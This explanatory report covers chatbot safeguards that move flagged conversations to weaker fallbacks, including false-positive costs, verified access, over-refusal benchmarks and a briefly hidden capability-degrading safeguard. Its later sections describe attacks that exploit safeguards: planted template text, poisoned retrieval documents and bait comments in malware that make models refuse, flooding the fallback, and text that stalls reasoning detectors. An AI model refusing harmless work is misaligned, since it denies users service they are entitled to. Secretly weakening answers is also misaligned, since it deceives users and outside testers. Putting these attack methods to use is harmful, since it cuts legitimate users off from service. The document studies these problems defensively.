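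The original detector would also look much better at a service with more attackers. If 5 percent of conversations were hostile, it would flag 47,500 attacks and 9,500 ordinary conversations, so again only about one redirected user in six would be innocent. A detector's record at one company is therefore a poor guide to what share of the users it redirects at another will be innocent.

Separation can be worthwhile even when most redirected users are innocent. In the example, the detector flags 1 percent of ordinary users, well below the break-even point of 3.3 percent. It wrongly redirects 9,950 people, who each lose 60 percent of their conversation's value. Together, that is equivalent to losing 5,970 conversations completely, compared with 19,900 under blanket caution.

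The two-in-three figure matters more for the fallback's wording. About two in three customers who see the fallback are innocent, so a message accusing them of an attack would be wrong about twice as often as it was right. The shop should therefore write it for an innocent customer.

### Fable 5's first months

Fable 5, which hands flagged requests to a weaker model, is the largest public trial of separation so far. At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. It said that in the other sessions the model performed effectively as well as Mythos 5, the restricted version with some safeguards removed. Users in those sessions got the full capability that separation is meant to preserve.

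The 5 percent figure includes attacks and honest requests in subjects that Anthropic meant to block, as well as false positives, which are harmless requests that the detectors caught by mistake. The launch announcement doesn't give separate figures for the three groups. A long session with one flag also counts the same as one with ten.

Anthropic calls a detection a false positive only if the request falls outside the subjects its detectors are supposed to stop. Sending an honest pharmacologist's question about toxins to the weaker model therefore counts as a correct detection.

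If hostile sessions are rare, this figure means the detectors can't have wrongly redirected many more than 5 percent of ordinary ones. If blanket caution makes ordinary sessions 2 percent less useful, as in the first example, separation would still be better at that rate as long as each wrongly redirected session lost less than 40 percent of its usefulness. A loss that small seems plausible for someone with a health question that Opus 4.8 can answer well, but less so for a professional biologist.

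Some of the flagged requests were plainly harmless. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a reporter describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its launch and being moved to a weaker model. Fable 5 answered the question normally by the time the article came out.

The detector was this broad partly because Anthropic no longer thought it was enough to block a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, they outperformed specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous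 virus.

Such fears lead operators to set a wide safety margin. If a missed attack does 100 times as much harm as a wrongful redirection, an operator that wants to minimize total harm should redirect any conversation with more than about a 1 percent chance of being an attack. If the attack would be a million times as harmful, the threshold falls to about one in a million, and the operator will wrongly redirect many students. A shop worried about insults can't justify such a low threshold, because a missed insult does little harm.

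For its August 2026 update of the biology detector, Anthropic rewrote the rules for which content to allow or block, described harmless uses in more detail, and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then retrained the detector on new data based on those rules. In Anthropic's own tests, the new detector reduced biology fallbacks across the company's products by about 85 percent.

The 85 percent reduction left about 15 fallbacks for every 100 before the update. If the new detector still stops everything it should, at least 85 of the original 100 were unnecessary by Anthropic's standard. The company said it had checked that the detector still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research. It didn't include in its announcement how many attacks the old and new versions miss, so outsiders can't tell whether the update weakened security. The reduction applies only to biology, not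 to cybersecurity.

### Wrongly flagged programmers

The public record on OpenAI's Codex consists mostly of users' complaints. When OpenAI began sending high-risk Codex requests to GPT-5.2 in February 2026, it expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no percentage. Fortune (2026) reported in early March that Codex had more than 1.6 million weekly users, so even a mistake affecting one user in a thousand would reach 1,600 people a week.

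One customer on the Pro plan wrote in *Ask HN* (2026) that Codex suddenly became slower and felt different on the afternoon of February 12. The customer found in their logs that GPT-5.2 was answering. This happened again after they verified their identity with OpenAI. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, another user complained that false cybersecurity flags were locking people out of a model they had been using.

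The cause of the February flags is uncertain. In a Hacker News discussion started by usefulposter, a commenter claimed that a bug had wrongly flagged some users and that OpenAI appeared to have fixed it. Nothing in the comment shows that its writer worked for OpenAI. Another commenter objected to paying for a request that a worse model had handled, a loss that a measure of answer quality would not capture.

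Complaints continued in April. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a blog post, collects reports from the site where users report problems to Codex's developers. One user had been reorganizing a user interface in their own code and said that none of their requests concerned security. Another was preparing an entry for a machine learning competition, and a third was working on a video downloader that used cookies from their own browser. OpenAI thanked the first user and said the report would help tune the classifier.

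Such reports can help show what kinds of work get flagged, but they can't show how common false positives are. People whose work goes smoothly rarely post about it, and someone who complains may not mention the request that triggered the flag. The blog post's list includes login code, cookies, network protocols and security tests, although the blogger inferred why each one triggers the detector.

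A shop's detector would probably also wrongly flag some kinds of customers more than others. A customer who writes "someone hacked my account and changed the refund address" uses many of the same words as a thief. If the detector sends him to the fallback, the shop has restricted a fraud victim when he most needs help. The shop should therefore check which customers its detector flags, as well as how many.

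### Verified access and whom it leaves out

AI companies offer verified access to people whose honest work resembles an attack. These users prove who they are and get looser safeguards. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains the need for this with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer or a criminal. Evidence about the person might show which, even though the words alone don't.

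Looser safeguards make more sense once verification has removed most attackers. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 20 percent of security testers' honest conversations. If 0.5 percent of conversations are hostile, it redirects about 42 honest ones for every attack it stops. If verification reduces the hostile share to 0.01 percent, the same detector redirects about 2,100 honest conversations for every attack. These numbers are also invented, but they show how a detector that makes sense for the public can mostly inconvenience a verified group.

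OpenAI's program verified individuals and also let companies request access for a whole team. Researchers who needed even more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only program. Members still had to obey rules against creating malware or testing other people's systems without permission.

These programs have since become more elaborate. Anthropic says its Cyber Verification Program now has three levels of access instead of one, starting with the models Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Applicants supply details for an identity check, describe their security work and confirm that they have the security controls their level requires. OpenAI now calls its basic approval Daybreak Blue and requires a separate approval, Daybreak Red, for its specialist models. It ties each Blue approval to a particular person or service, project, model and product, so a tester approved for one project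 may still trigger the detector in another.

Independent workers get less from these programs than organizations do. Anthropic lets API and Enterprise customers apply for any level. Independent researchers, free software maintainers and bug bounty hunters can apply as individuals, but currently only for the Defense level. Some of them do the same work as a security firm's staff but have no employer to vouch for them.

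Access is even more restricted in biology, where OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. A student or small laboratory without such an agreement cannot join the program, however harmless the research.

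Privacy rules can exclude large organizations too. In April 2026, the application form in Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* excluded organizations whose agreements bar Anthropic from storing their conversations. By July, these organizations could set up a separate workspace with storage turned on. This helps a company that can let Anthropic store some of its security work, but not one whose rules forbid any storage.

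People who use a model through another company's product may find that neither company can verify them. In *Cyber blocks*, a developer of security software who used Opus 4.8 through the programming tool Cursor reported that the detector stopped most prompts. When the developer applied to Anthropic, it told them to ask Cursor about access. Cursor said it was still working on verification and would offer it to Enterprise teams first.

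Verified access is also a poor remedy for someone who was only reorganizing a user interface. They have no security work to describe on an application, and an identity check would make them prove their innocence because of the detector's mistake. OpenAI said it wanted very few users to need its program, and that requires a better detector.

### Tests that pair attacks with harmless requests

An operator can make a chatbot look safe by having it refuse almost everything, so a test that contains only attacks is a poor measure of how well the chatbot serves ordinary users. Two new benchmarks pair each attack with a similar request that the chatbot should fulfill.

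In *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays a customer who tries to talk a shop's chatbot into breaking a rule, for instance by sending a new gift card to an outside email address without the required approval. The simulated attacker cannot see the shop's rules and adapts its story to the chatbot's replies. In the matched harmless task, a customer asks for a refund to a gift card already on the account.

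When the attacker runs out of tactics, it asks for whatever solution the rules do allow, if there is one. The chatbot passes only if it has avoided the forbidden action and now completes the permitted one. A chatbot that keeps treating the customer as an enemy therefore fails, even if it never gave anything away. The researchers also calculate a paired score:

paired score = average of (attack safely refused: 1 or 0) × (share of matched harmless tasks completed)

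For each attack, a chatbot scores 0.5 if it refuses the attack and completes one of the two matched tasks, and 0 if it refuses everything.

The researchers tested six models, first alone and then with each of two defenses that check an action before the shop's software carries it out. Tool-Guard compares the action with fixed rules and the shop's records. Policy-Guard uses a language model to read the whole conversation and decide whether to allow the action. When either defense blocks an action, the chatbot receives the reason and the conversation continues.

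| Defense | Attack tasks failed | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 54.7% |
| Tool-Guard | 30.9% | 63.3% |
| Policy-Guard | 29.9% | 56.8% |

Policy-Guard did slightly better against attacks, but much of its benefit disappeared when the scoring included harmless tasks. With Claude Opus 4.8, it raised the refusal rate from 71.1 to 74.7 percent but lowered the paired score from 66.4 to 63.7 percent, which suggests that the chatbot completed fewer harmless tasks. The tests derive from only 17 basic scenarios, so differences of a few points may be noise. Tool-Guard, however, improved the paired score for all six models. A fixed check also treats angry and calm customers the same, because it depends on facts such as which card paid for the order.

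The study also casts doubt on sparing ordinary users by relaxing the safeguards for anyone who has behaved well so far. When the simulated customer first completed an unrelated, legitimate task in the same chat, the models failed 56 percent of the attack tasks on average, up from 39 percent. An attacker can easily behave well for a few messages, so a good start to a conversation is much weaker evidence than a verified identity.

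*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks in seven fields, including finance and software operations. It paired the attacks with "safe twins", closely matched requests that the rules permit. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Attacks that led to an unsafe action | Safe twins completed | Safe twins wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 95% | 6% |
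| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 74% | 16% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 98% | 9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58% | 62% | 32% |

Opus 4.6 resisted attacks about as well as the best model but completed far fewer of the harmless requests. With a cautious main model, people whose requests resemble attacks can therefore lose much more than the 2 percent in the first example. Mistral Large 3 did badly at both, so refusing more harmless requests doesn't necessarily make a model safer.

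The exact BLINDSPOT figures may be unreliable. The last two columns add up to 107 percent for Llama, so they can't both be shares of the same conversations. For all 13 models, the rate of wrongly refused twins is exactly one percentage point below the overall rate of wrongful refusals. Separate measurements would rarely differ by the same amount every time. Asif and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and the large differences between models are more credible than the small ones.

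Neither benchmark moves a conversation into fallback dialogue, so neither measures what customers lose when they are redirected by mistake. A shop could adapt the method by writing a harmless counterpart to each attack it is worried about and running both through its detector and fallback. If the attack is a false claim to be an employee, the counterpart might be a real employee asking about their own order. The shop would then count how many harmless customers still got their refund, including those the detector flagged.

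## Whether the user should be told of the switch

If the chatbot announces that it has switched to restricted replies, a customer whom the detector flagged by mistake can rephrase his message, complain, ask for a member of staff or shop elsewhere. Without the notice, he may just decide that the chatbot is bad. But an attacker also sees the notice, and learns from it whether his latest wording got past the detector.

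Anthropic shows a notice in its apps whenever a flagged request moves to a weaker model, and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. Without such a label, users have to investigate which model replied, as the Codex customer did by searching their logs.

Visible switches also make tests of a model easier to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports Terminal-Bench scores of 88 percent for Mythos and 84.3 percent for Fable. In 20.9 percent of Fable's trials, a safeguard stopped it and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. These switches probably explain most of the gap between the scores. If the safeguards had secretly weakened Fable's answers instead, an outside tester would have attributed the lower score to the model itself.

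Notifying users also helps the operator, because users can report a mistaken switch only if they know it happened. Anthropic asks people to report mistakes and uses the reports to narrow its safeguards.

### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the model's safeguards for cybersecurity and biology visibly moved flagged requests to another model. Another safeguard, for frontier AI development, covered requests about building the most advanced language models, such as how to set up the infrastructure for training them. In the original passage of the system card, a document on the model's safety, Anthropic wrote that this safeguard would "not be visible to the user" and would not hand the request to a different model (quoted in Willison, 2026).

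Instead, Anthropic's software would deliberately weaken Fable 5's answer, and the user would see no sign of it. The software might change the model's prompt, adjust its internal computations to steer its behavior, or apply a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

Some news coverage, including *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), described the safeguard as a secret switch to a weaker model. The hidden safeguard instead held a stronger model back. This difference matters to users because a reply from Opus 4.8 is at least that model's honest attempt.

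Anthropic was worried that Claude could speed up AI development at companies with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it argued that the safeguard would stop those most willing to break the ban. A spokesperson later told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the safeguard was also meant to protect national security by keeping foreign adversaries from using Claude to catch up in advanced chips.

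Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) collects many of their posts in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy appalling, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". Understanding AI reported that other critics feared academics could no longer measure the model's abilities reliably.

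Some critics opposed the restriction as well as the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, who cofounded the research group Fast.ai, argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the policy would hold back people who build AI for medical research. A visible switch wouldn't resolve either complaint. Thezvi thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction and that the secrecy was the serious mistake.

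On June 10, the day after the release, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly move to Opus 4.8. It also promised developers a reason for each refusal and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". On June 11 it revised the system card to match.

Willison (2026) also quotes Anthropic as explaining that it chose secrecy because people can probe a visible safeguard, and making one robust takes time. The company said an invisible safeguard could target requests more narrowly, which let it release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives. A spokesperson warned Goldman that users might now see more false positives while Anthropic refined its detectors.

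### Fewer false positives, at a higher cost each

Anthropic reasonably argues that attackers who can see whether a detector fires can reword a forbidden request until it barely gets through. The operator then has to extend the detector to similar requests, many of them harmless. This safety margin can be smaller if attackers can't see when the detector fires.

A hidden mistake usually does the user more harm than a visible one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hidden safeguard wrongly weakens the answers of 1 user in 10,000, who wastes eight hours on bad advice. A visible safeguard wrongly redirects 10 users in 10,000, who each lose ten minutes. For every 10,000 users, the hidden safeguard wastes 480 minutes and the visible one 100. The visible safeguard would have to wrongly redirect 48 users in 10,000 to waste as much time as the hidden one.

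The increase in false positives may also have been temporary. By September 2026, Anthropic listed frontier AI development among the three subjects with its lowest false positive rates, even though the switch had been visible since June. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't check the claim.

### What an attacker learns from each notice

An attacker who sees a single notice learns only that the detector fired, but can learn more over many attempts. At best, each yes-or-no result halves the number of possible explanations for the detector's behavior, so ten results can distinguish among 1,024. Real detectors are messier, but an attacker who can try often enough may still work out roughly what they miss.

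Notices also save the attacker work. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 200 chance of getting past the detector, and any answer from the main model is useful to him. He needs 200 attempts on average whether or not the switch is visible, but with a notice he has to check only the answer that got through instead of all 200.

| Time to check one answer | Total with a visible switch | Total with a hidden switch |
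|---|---|---|
| 1 second (software tests it) | 1 second | About 3 minutes |
| 30 minutes (an expert reads it) | 30 minutes | 100 hours |
| 2 weeks (a laboratory tries it) | 2 weeks | Nearly 8 years |

Hiding the switch gives little protection when an attacker can test the answers automatically, as is possible with much computer code. It could help more in biology, where experiments are slow.

An attacker may also detect a hidden switch by noticing that the fallback responds more slowly or in a different style, or by sending the same request from two accounts and comparing the replies. A canned reply is nearly impossible to hide because anyone who gets the same sentence twice can recognize a script, so secrecy is realistic only when a model writes the fallback.

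### Limiting the feedback without hiding the switch

An operator can tell users about the switch and still make the information less useful to attackers, for example by keeping the explanation vague. Anthropic gives developers a broad category, such as cybersecurity, and a short description of the possible harm, but doesn't identify the words that triggered the detector. An attacker learns little from the category because he already knew what subject he was asking about. Honest users can tell whether to apply for verified access, although a programmer who has attached twenty files may not know which one to remove.

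Turning off streaming also helps, because a reply that stops midway shows an attacker roughly where the detector fired.

Rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send in a given time, slow down probing. In June 2026, Anthropic didn't count a refusal toward the limit if it came before any output, so attempts blocked that way didn't use up an attacker's allowance. Anthropic now counts them. An attacker who needs 10,000 attempts and can make 100 an hour per account would take about four days with one account, or one hour with 100 accounts.

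Signals about the account can help with that problem. Anthropic mentions "account trust signals" among the ways it is trying to block fewer legitimate requests, but doesn't say what those signals are. An operator might consider an account's age, its payment history and how often the detector has flagged it. The detector could then be more lenient with established customers and stricter with a hundred accounts that opened on the same day, but it would also wrongly flag more honest newcomers.

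Charging for blocked requests makes each attempt cost money, and Anthropic has changed its policy on this twice in 2026. From June 2, API customers no longer paid for refusals that came before any output, according to Anthropic's list of product updates, *Claude Platform*. This was fairer to people the detector stopped by mistake, but it also made many failed attacks free.

By September, Anthropic was charging again for such refusals in three categories: biology, frontier AI development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic says the charge is meant "to disrupt coordinated attacks" on its safeguards. Even with few false positives in these categories, a biologist flagged by mistake still pays for a request that produced nothing.

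The charge deters an attacker more when the requests are long. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* price Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens. At that price, a blocked request of 500 tokens would cost half a cent, and 10,000 of them would cost $50. If each attempt included 50,000 tokens of earlier conversation, 10,000 attempts would cost $5,000, before any discount for repeated text. The charge could make a large attack that uses long conversations expensive, but someone trying a few dozen short messages would hardly notice it.

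A shop with a free chatbot can't charge customers for blocked messages, so it would have to rely on the other measures.

### Whether the notice reaches the customer

When a company builds a chatbot on Anthropic's API, its software receives the handover marker and the name of the model that answered, but the customer sees neither unless the company displays them. The marker appears only on turns when a detector stops a model. Later messages that go straight to the fallback model carry no marker, so the company's software should check the model's name on every turn.

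A shop could write a notice like this:

```
Some features are unavailable in this chat right now.
Your refund request is still open. You can rephrase your
last message or ask for a member of staff.
```

The customer learns what has changed and what he can do next, but an attacker gets no hint about which words to change.

### Decoy replies

An operator could make the feedback false instead of limiting it. A decoy reply looks like the answer a suspected attacker wanted but contains nothing useful. He may stop trying if he believes it, and if he knows that the operator uses decoys, he has to check every answer.

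Network defenders already use a similar trick called a honeypot, a fake system set up to attract intruders. A honeypot rarely deceives honest people, because they have no reason to connect to it. But a chatbot's detector checks everyone's messages, and when attacks are rare, most of the people it flags may be innocent. Decoys in a chatbot would therefore deceive many more honest users.

The hidden safeguard in Fable 5 was close to a decoy, because it gave weaker answers to people Anthropic suspected of building competing models, without telling them. Anthropic abandoned it too quickly for anyone to learn whether such answers fool attackers, but its development shows that they can be hard to produce. According to the Anthropic system card, early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in the model, though the launched version didn't increase those signs.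 A decoy that visibly confuses the model would also be easy to spot.

The main moral objection is that decoys are deceptive. Claude's Constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave, says Claude should either help as well as it can or be open about where it falls short. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the hidden safeguard plausibly went against this commitment. Anthropic had trained the model to be honest about its effort, then added software that made its answers misleading.

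Forethought also worries about the precedent. A company could use the same methods to make a model favor a government, or give worse answers to members of one political party, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Forethought wants AI companies to promise not to alter answers secretly, and to apply their published rules to the whole system as well as the model.

An operator doesn't seem to owe an honest answer to someone who is trying to make a weapon, which is an argument for decoys. But the operator often can't tell which users are trying to make one. And once users know that a company sends decoys, they have reason to suspect any answer that seems weak, even when it is an ordinary mistake.

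Decoys also do the most harm to honest users in the subjects where they work best against attackers. If an answer about a toxin takes two weeks of laboratory work to check, a pharmacologist whom the detector flags by mistake needs those two weeks too, and he might base a safety decision on the false answer before he finds out. If the answer is easy to check, he and the attacker both find out quickly.

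At the shop, a decoy might confirm a refund that the payment system never sends. A thief might leave the chat satisfied, but a customer who had written to report that someone had hacked his account might do the same. He would then wait for the money while the thief still had access.

The shop can slow down a suspected thief without lying to him by accepting the refund request, holding the payment and telling him that staff will review it within a day. A thief would then wait up to a day to learn whether each attempt had worked, and an honest customer would get his refund up to a day late.

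## How attackers exploit the redirection

An outsider who can get text into a customer's conversation can deliberately trigger the detector, so the customer gets the fallback. The aim is denial of service, which means stopping a service from reaching its legitimate users. The attack relies on a false positive, unlike a jailbreak, which relies on a false negative. Making the detector flag more readily therefore helps it catch other attacks but makes this one easier.

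The attacker who planted the line in the refund customer's receipt could steal his money only if the model followed it, but a planted line can set off the detector even if the model ignores it.

### Blocking someone else's requests

*LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) measured how often added text could make a detector block harmless requests. The attacker has to change what the victim's software sends. Many programs wrap the user's words in a prompt template, which is a stored text of instructions. The attacker might alter that template through a software flaw or trick the victim into installing a malicious one. In the stronger version of the attack, the attacker also has a copy of the detector to study. In the weaker version, the attacker can only send it requests and see what it blocks.

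The main target was Llama Guard 3, a detector that Meta lets anyone download. An attacker with a copy to study could make it block over 97 percent of harmless requests by adding about 30 characters of ordinary English words. The table shows results with no limits on the added text.

| System | Attacker's access | Blocked, text at the end | Blocked, text at a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Has a copy | 98.8% | 83.5% |
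| Llama Guard 3 | Requests only | 85.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Requests only | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | Requests only | 15.5% | 12.0% |

The two GPT models had no separate detector in this test, so "blocked" means the model itself refused. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resisted the attacks better because it reasons before answering. That explanation is doubtful, since GPT-4o doesn't work through problems at length before answering. Text designed for Llama Guard 3 also worked on 65.8 percent of requests to its predecessor but only 0.7 percent of requests to GPT-4o.

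An attacker can also corrupt the data a company uses to fine-tune a model. After training on 20 corrupted examples, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8 percent of harmless requests that contained a chosen phrase, and GPT-4o refused 12.5 percent.

The researchers tried two defenses on the detectors, randomly altering the incoming text and adding text designed to counter the attack. Both lowered the attack's success rate but left the detector catching fewer than 30 percent of harmful requests and flagging more than 10 percent of harmless ones. The researchers also recommend inspecting the template by hand when many requests fail. This takes little effort and would remove the attacker's added text, but somebody has to notice the failures first.

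The paper first appeared in 2024, and all of these systems are now old, so the exact percentages are out of date. Newer tests use an attacker who needs much less access.

### Documents that make an assistant refuse

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents before answering and give the model the best matches along with the question. If outsiders can add to the collection, as on a wiki or a forum, they can get their own text into the model's input without tampering with any software.

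Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, tested an attacker who can add one document for each question he wants to block. He can't see how the assistant works, change other documents or practice on the assistant beforehand. The researchers tested nine models on 200 questions from each of three public collections, counting only questions that a model had answered before the attack. Under attack, GPT-5.2 refused or failed to answer 68.5 to 94.5 percent of them, depending on the collection. The lowest rate for any model on any collection was 46 percent.

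For GPT-5.2, the attack failed mostly when the search didn't return the planted document. The search returned it for 71 to 100 percent of the questions, and in more than 90 percent of those cases, the model didn't answer.

These documents also carried over between models much better than the added text in the older study. Documents that the researchers had tested only on a small Llama model stopped GPT-5.2 from answering 83.3 percent of the questions in one collection. Li and colleagues think this is because developers train their models to refuse similar things. If so, a fallback model that reads the same document will often refuse as well. Anthropic's handover wouldn't start in this case, because no detector has fired.

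The researchers tested six defenses with GPT-5.2. The figures are the shares of questions that the attack still blocked.

| Defense | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| Reword the question before searching | 74.1% | 43.8% | 95.4% |
| Filter out documents with hidden instructions | 76.9% | 71.2% | 83.1% |
| Check that documents fit the question | 71.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% |
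| Check each refusal a second time | 75.9% | 66.0% | 93.8% |
| Check new documents for plausibility | 75.0% | 64.7% | 92.3% |
| Run a fake news detector on new documents | 53.7% | 67.3% | 76.9% |

No defense worked well on all three collections. Two defenses made the attack slightly more successful in some cases, and the researchers think this can happen when filters discard legitimate documents and leave the planted one. Checking refusals a second time had almost no effect, because the planted document gives the checker a plausible reason to refuse.

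The attacker has to guess what people will ask. This is hard with a general assistant but easy with a shop's chatbot, because many customers ask about refunds and delivery. The simplest protection is to let the chatbot search only pages that staff wrote, but then it can't use product reviews or the customer forum, which may have the useful answers.

### Malware that sets off the safeguards

Attackers are already using this idea against security teams, who increasingly ask AI models to examine suspicious files. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) describes a script from a Russia-aligned group that usually targets transport and energy organizations. The security company ESET found a comment in the script that did nothing when the script ran. ESET says it was meant to make an AI model stop analyzing the file before reaching the harmful part.

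JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* describes a test of several assistants on malware with similar bait. Every Claude setup blocked the analysis. Gemini blocked it through the API but not in its chatbot, while ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and identified both the bait and the hidden code. In the blocked cases, the model had often begun to describe the suspicious code when a safeguard replaced its answer with a refusal.

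That result favors letting the main model judge hostile text by itself, since the models that reached the end treated the bait as part of the evidence. But the planted documents in the previous study made the main models refuse even without a separate detector, so removing the detector doesn't solve the problem.

This may be partly because safeguards react to words more than to purpose. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of 2,390 prompts from a cyber defense competition, found that offensive vocabulary made a refusal 2.72 times as likely.

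The trick has limits. According to an analysis quoted in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), it works on scanners that give a file to a model without marking the contents as untrusted. Conventional tools that look for known patterns or watch what a program does still work. WeLiveSecurity, ESET's news site, recommends that a missing answer should trigger further checks and that no single model's output should be enough to classify code as safe. This requires a second round of analysis for every file that a model declines to read, including harmless ones.

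Ordinary users face the same risk on a smaller scale. Anthropic warns users of its apps that "content you didn't type" can cause a fallback. An attacker who can write to a file or web page that the assistant reads could therefore set off a detector in someone else's chat.

### One planted file in a 20-turn chat

How much a victim loses depends on the rule for returning to normal dialogue and on what happens to the poisoned file. The table shows how many turns a customer spends in the fallback during a 20-turn support chat in which the chatbot reads the file at turn 4.

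| | Fallback covers one message | Fallback covers the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shop removes the file | 1 turn | 17 turns |
| File stays in the history | 17 turns | 17 turns |

The customer loses only turn 4 if the shop both removes the file and uses the short rule. If the file stays, the detector rereads it every turn and keeps firing. If the rule covers the whole conversation, removing the file comes too late. An account-wide rule could extend the damage to the customer's next chat, even though he has typed nothing hostile.

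To remove the right thing, the shop has to find out whether the trigger came from the customer's messages or from one of the files. Its software could run the detector separately on the messages and on each file. With five files, this adds six checks, but only for chats the detector has already flagged. This will miss files that cause trouble only in combination with a particular question. For those, the software could leave out one file at a time and see whether the answer comes back, which takes a full model call for each file. Li and colleagues did not test either method as a defense.

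Once the shop knows the trigger is in a file, it can remove the file and leave the customer in the normal dialogue. The customer may lose something he needs, such as proof of delivery, so staff should be able to open the original. The shop also gives up some security, because an attacker can put his own hostile request in a file, claim that somebody else wrote it, and try again without a mark against his account. The shop could still count how often one account uploads files that set off the detector.

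Tracing matters most when many chats use the same document. Suppose a poisoned page in the shop's help forum turns up in 1,000 chats a day and each chat loses 17 turns, for a total of 17,000 turns a day. If the software detects the shared document after 20 flagged chats and withdraws it, the chats lose 340 turns in total. With chats spread evenly through the day, the attack lasts about half an hour.

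Attackers can also exploit automatic withdrawal. Someone could open 20 chats, ask hostile questions about the official refund policy, and get that page withdrawn. The software should therefore test a page with harmless questions before withdrawing it. A person should probably decide whether to withdraw pages that customers rely on, although this slows the response to a real attack.

The shop may also pay for the attack. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests to deter attackers, and it bills whoever sent the request. If a planted document triggered the block, the sender is the shop, not the attacker. At Fable 5.1's price, 1,000 blocked requests of 20,000 tokens each would cost the shop up to $200.

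### Flooding the fallback

A fallback usually has less capacity than the normal dialogue because operators expect few conversations to need it. An attacker can use up that capacity by sending hostile messages, leaving none for ordinary users whom the detector flags by mistake.

According to Anthropic's June 2026 guide for developers, each model has its own rate limits, and the API returns the main model's refusal if the fallback model is overloaded or over its limit. The guide tells developers to set the fallback model's limits high enough for the number of refusals they expect, "or fallbacks degrade to refusals under load".

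Attackers can overload the fallback model so that it refuses ordinary users. Suppose a shop's detector wrongly redirects 150 requests an hour and the fallback model can answer 300. If an attacker adds 1,000 flagged requests an hour, the model can answer only about 26 percent of the total. If it picks requests at random, it refuses about 111 of the 150 ordinary ones.

The shop could reserve 200 of the 300 places for customers with past orders. Their ordinary requests would then all get through, and the attacker would be limited to the other 100 places unless he had taken over older accounts. But the shop would pay for capacity that mostly sits idle, and new customers would have to compete with the attacker.

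Human staff are much easier to overwhelm than software. Ten agents who spend ten minutes on each chat can handle 60 chats an hour, so an attacker who opens one chat a minute can occupy all of them. Asking for an order number before connecting a customer to staff would stop many fake chats, but it would also stop a customer who can't log in to find the number because someone has stolen his account. A small, separate queue for account theft would help him, but an attacker could fill that queue too.

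As a last resort, the shop can send a canned reply with a reference number and a promise that staff will answer by email. The reply takes almost no computing power, so it keeps working when the fallback model fails. No published study seems to have tested any of these arrangements in a chatbot with a fallback, although reserved capacity and rate limits are common defenses for other online services.

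### Slowing the detector down

An attacker can also overload the detector, especially if it is a language model that writes out its reasoning before reaching a verdict. The attacker only needs to put text that prolongs this reasoning somewhere an AI agent will read it, such as a web page. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such text on eight models acting as the detector, and it made them write 13 to 63 times as much as usual.

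In one test, several agents shared a detector. A single poisoned document kept the detector busy for more than 12 minutes. The other agents, which had read nothing hostile, waited between 113 and 146 seconds, and the system as a whole got 23.3 percent less work done.

The operator can set a time limit, but then has to decide what happens when the detector runs out of time. Zhou and colleagues tried both options in a small online shop they had built, where an agent attempted ten tasks with a limit of 30 seconds per check. Without an attack, the agent completed five.

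When the software allowed any action whose check timed out, the agent completed six of the ten tasks. In one of them, it entered payment details and placed an order while ten of its checks timed out. When the software blocked such actions instead, it stopped 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed three tasks. Ten tasks are too few to draw much from the difference between five and six completions, but the unreviewed purchase shows the danger of allowing actions whose checks time out.

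The researchers tested two other defenses. A prompt-injection filter assigned the planted text a near-zero probability of being an attack. A more capable detector model did worse, because it followed the planted text more faithfully and reasoned for even longer. They conclude that an attacker wins whichever option the operator chooses for when the detector runs out of time.

That conclusion may be too pessimistic for a shop, because the study tested only rules that treat every action the same way. When the check times out, the software could allow searches but hold payments. Customers could then keep browsing during an attack, though nobody could check out until the detector recovered.

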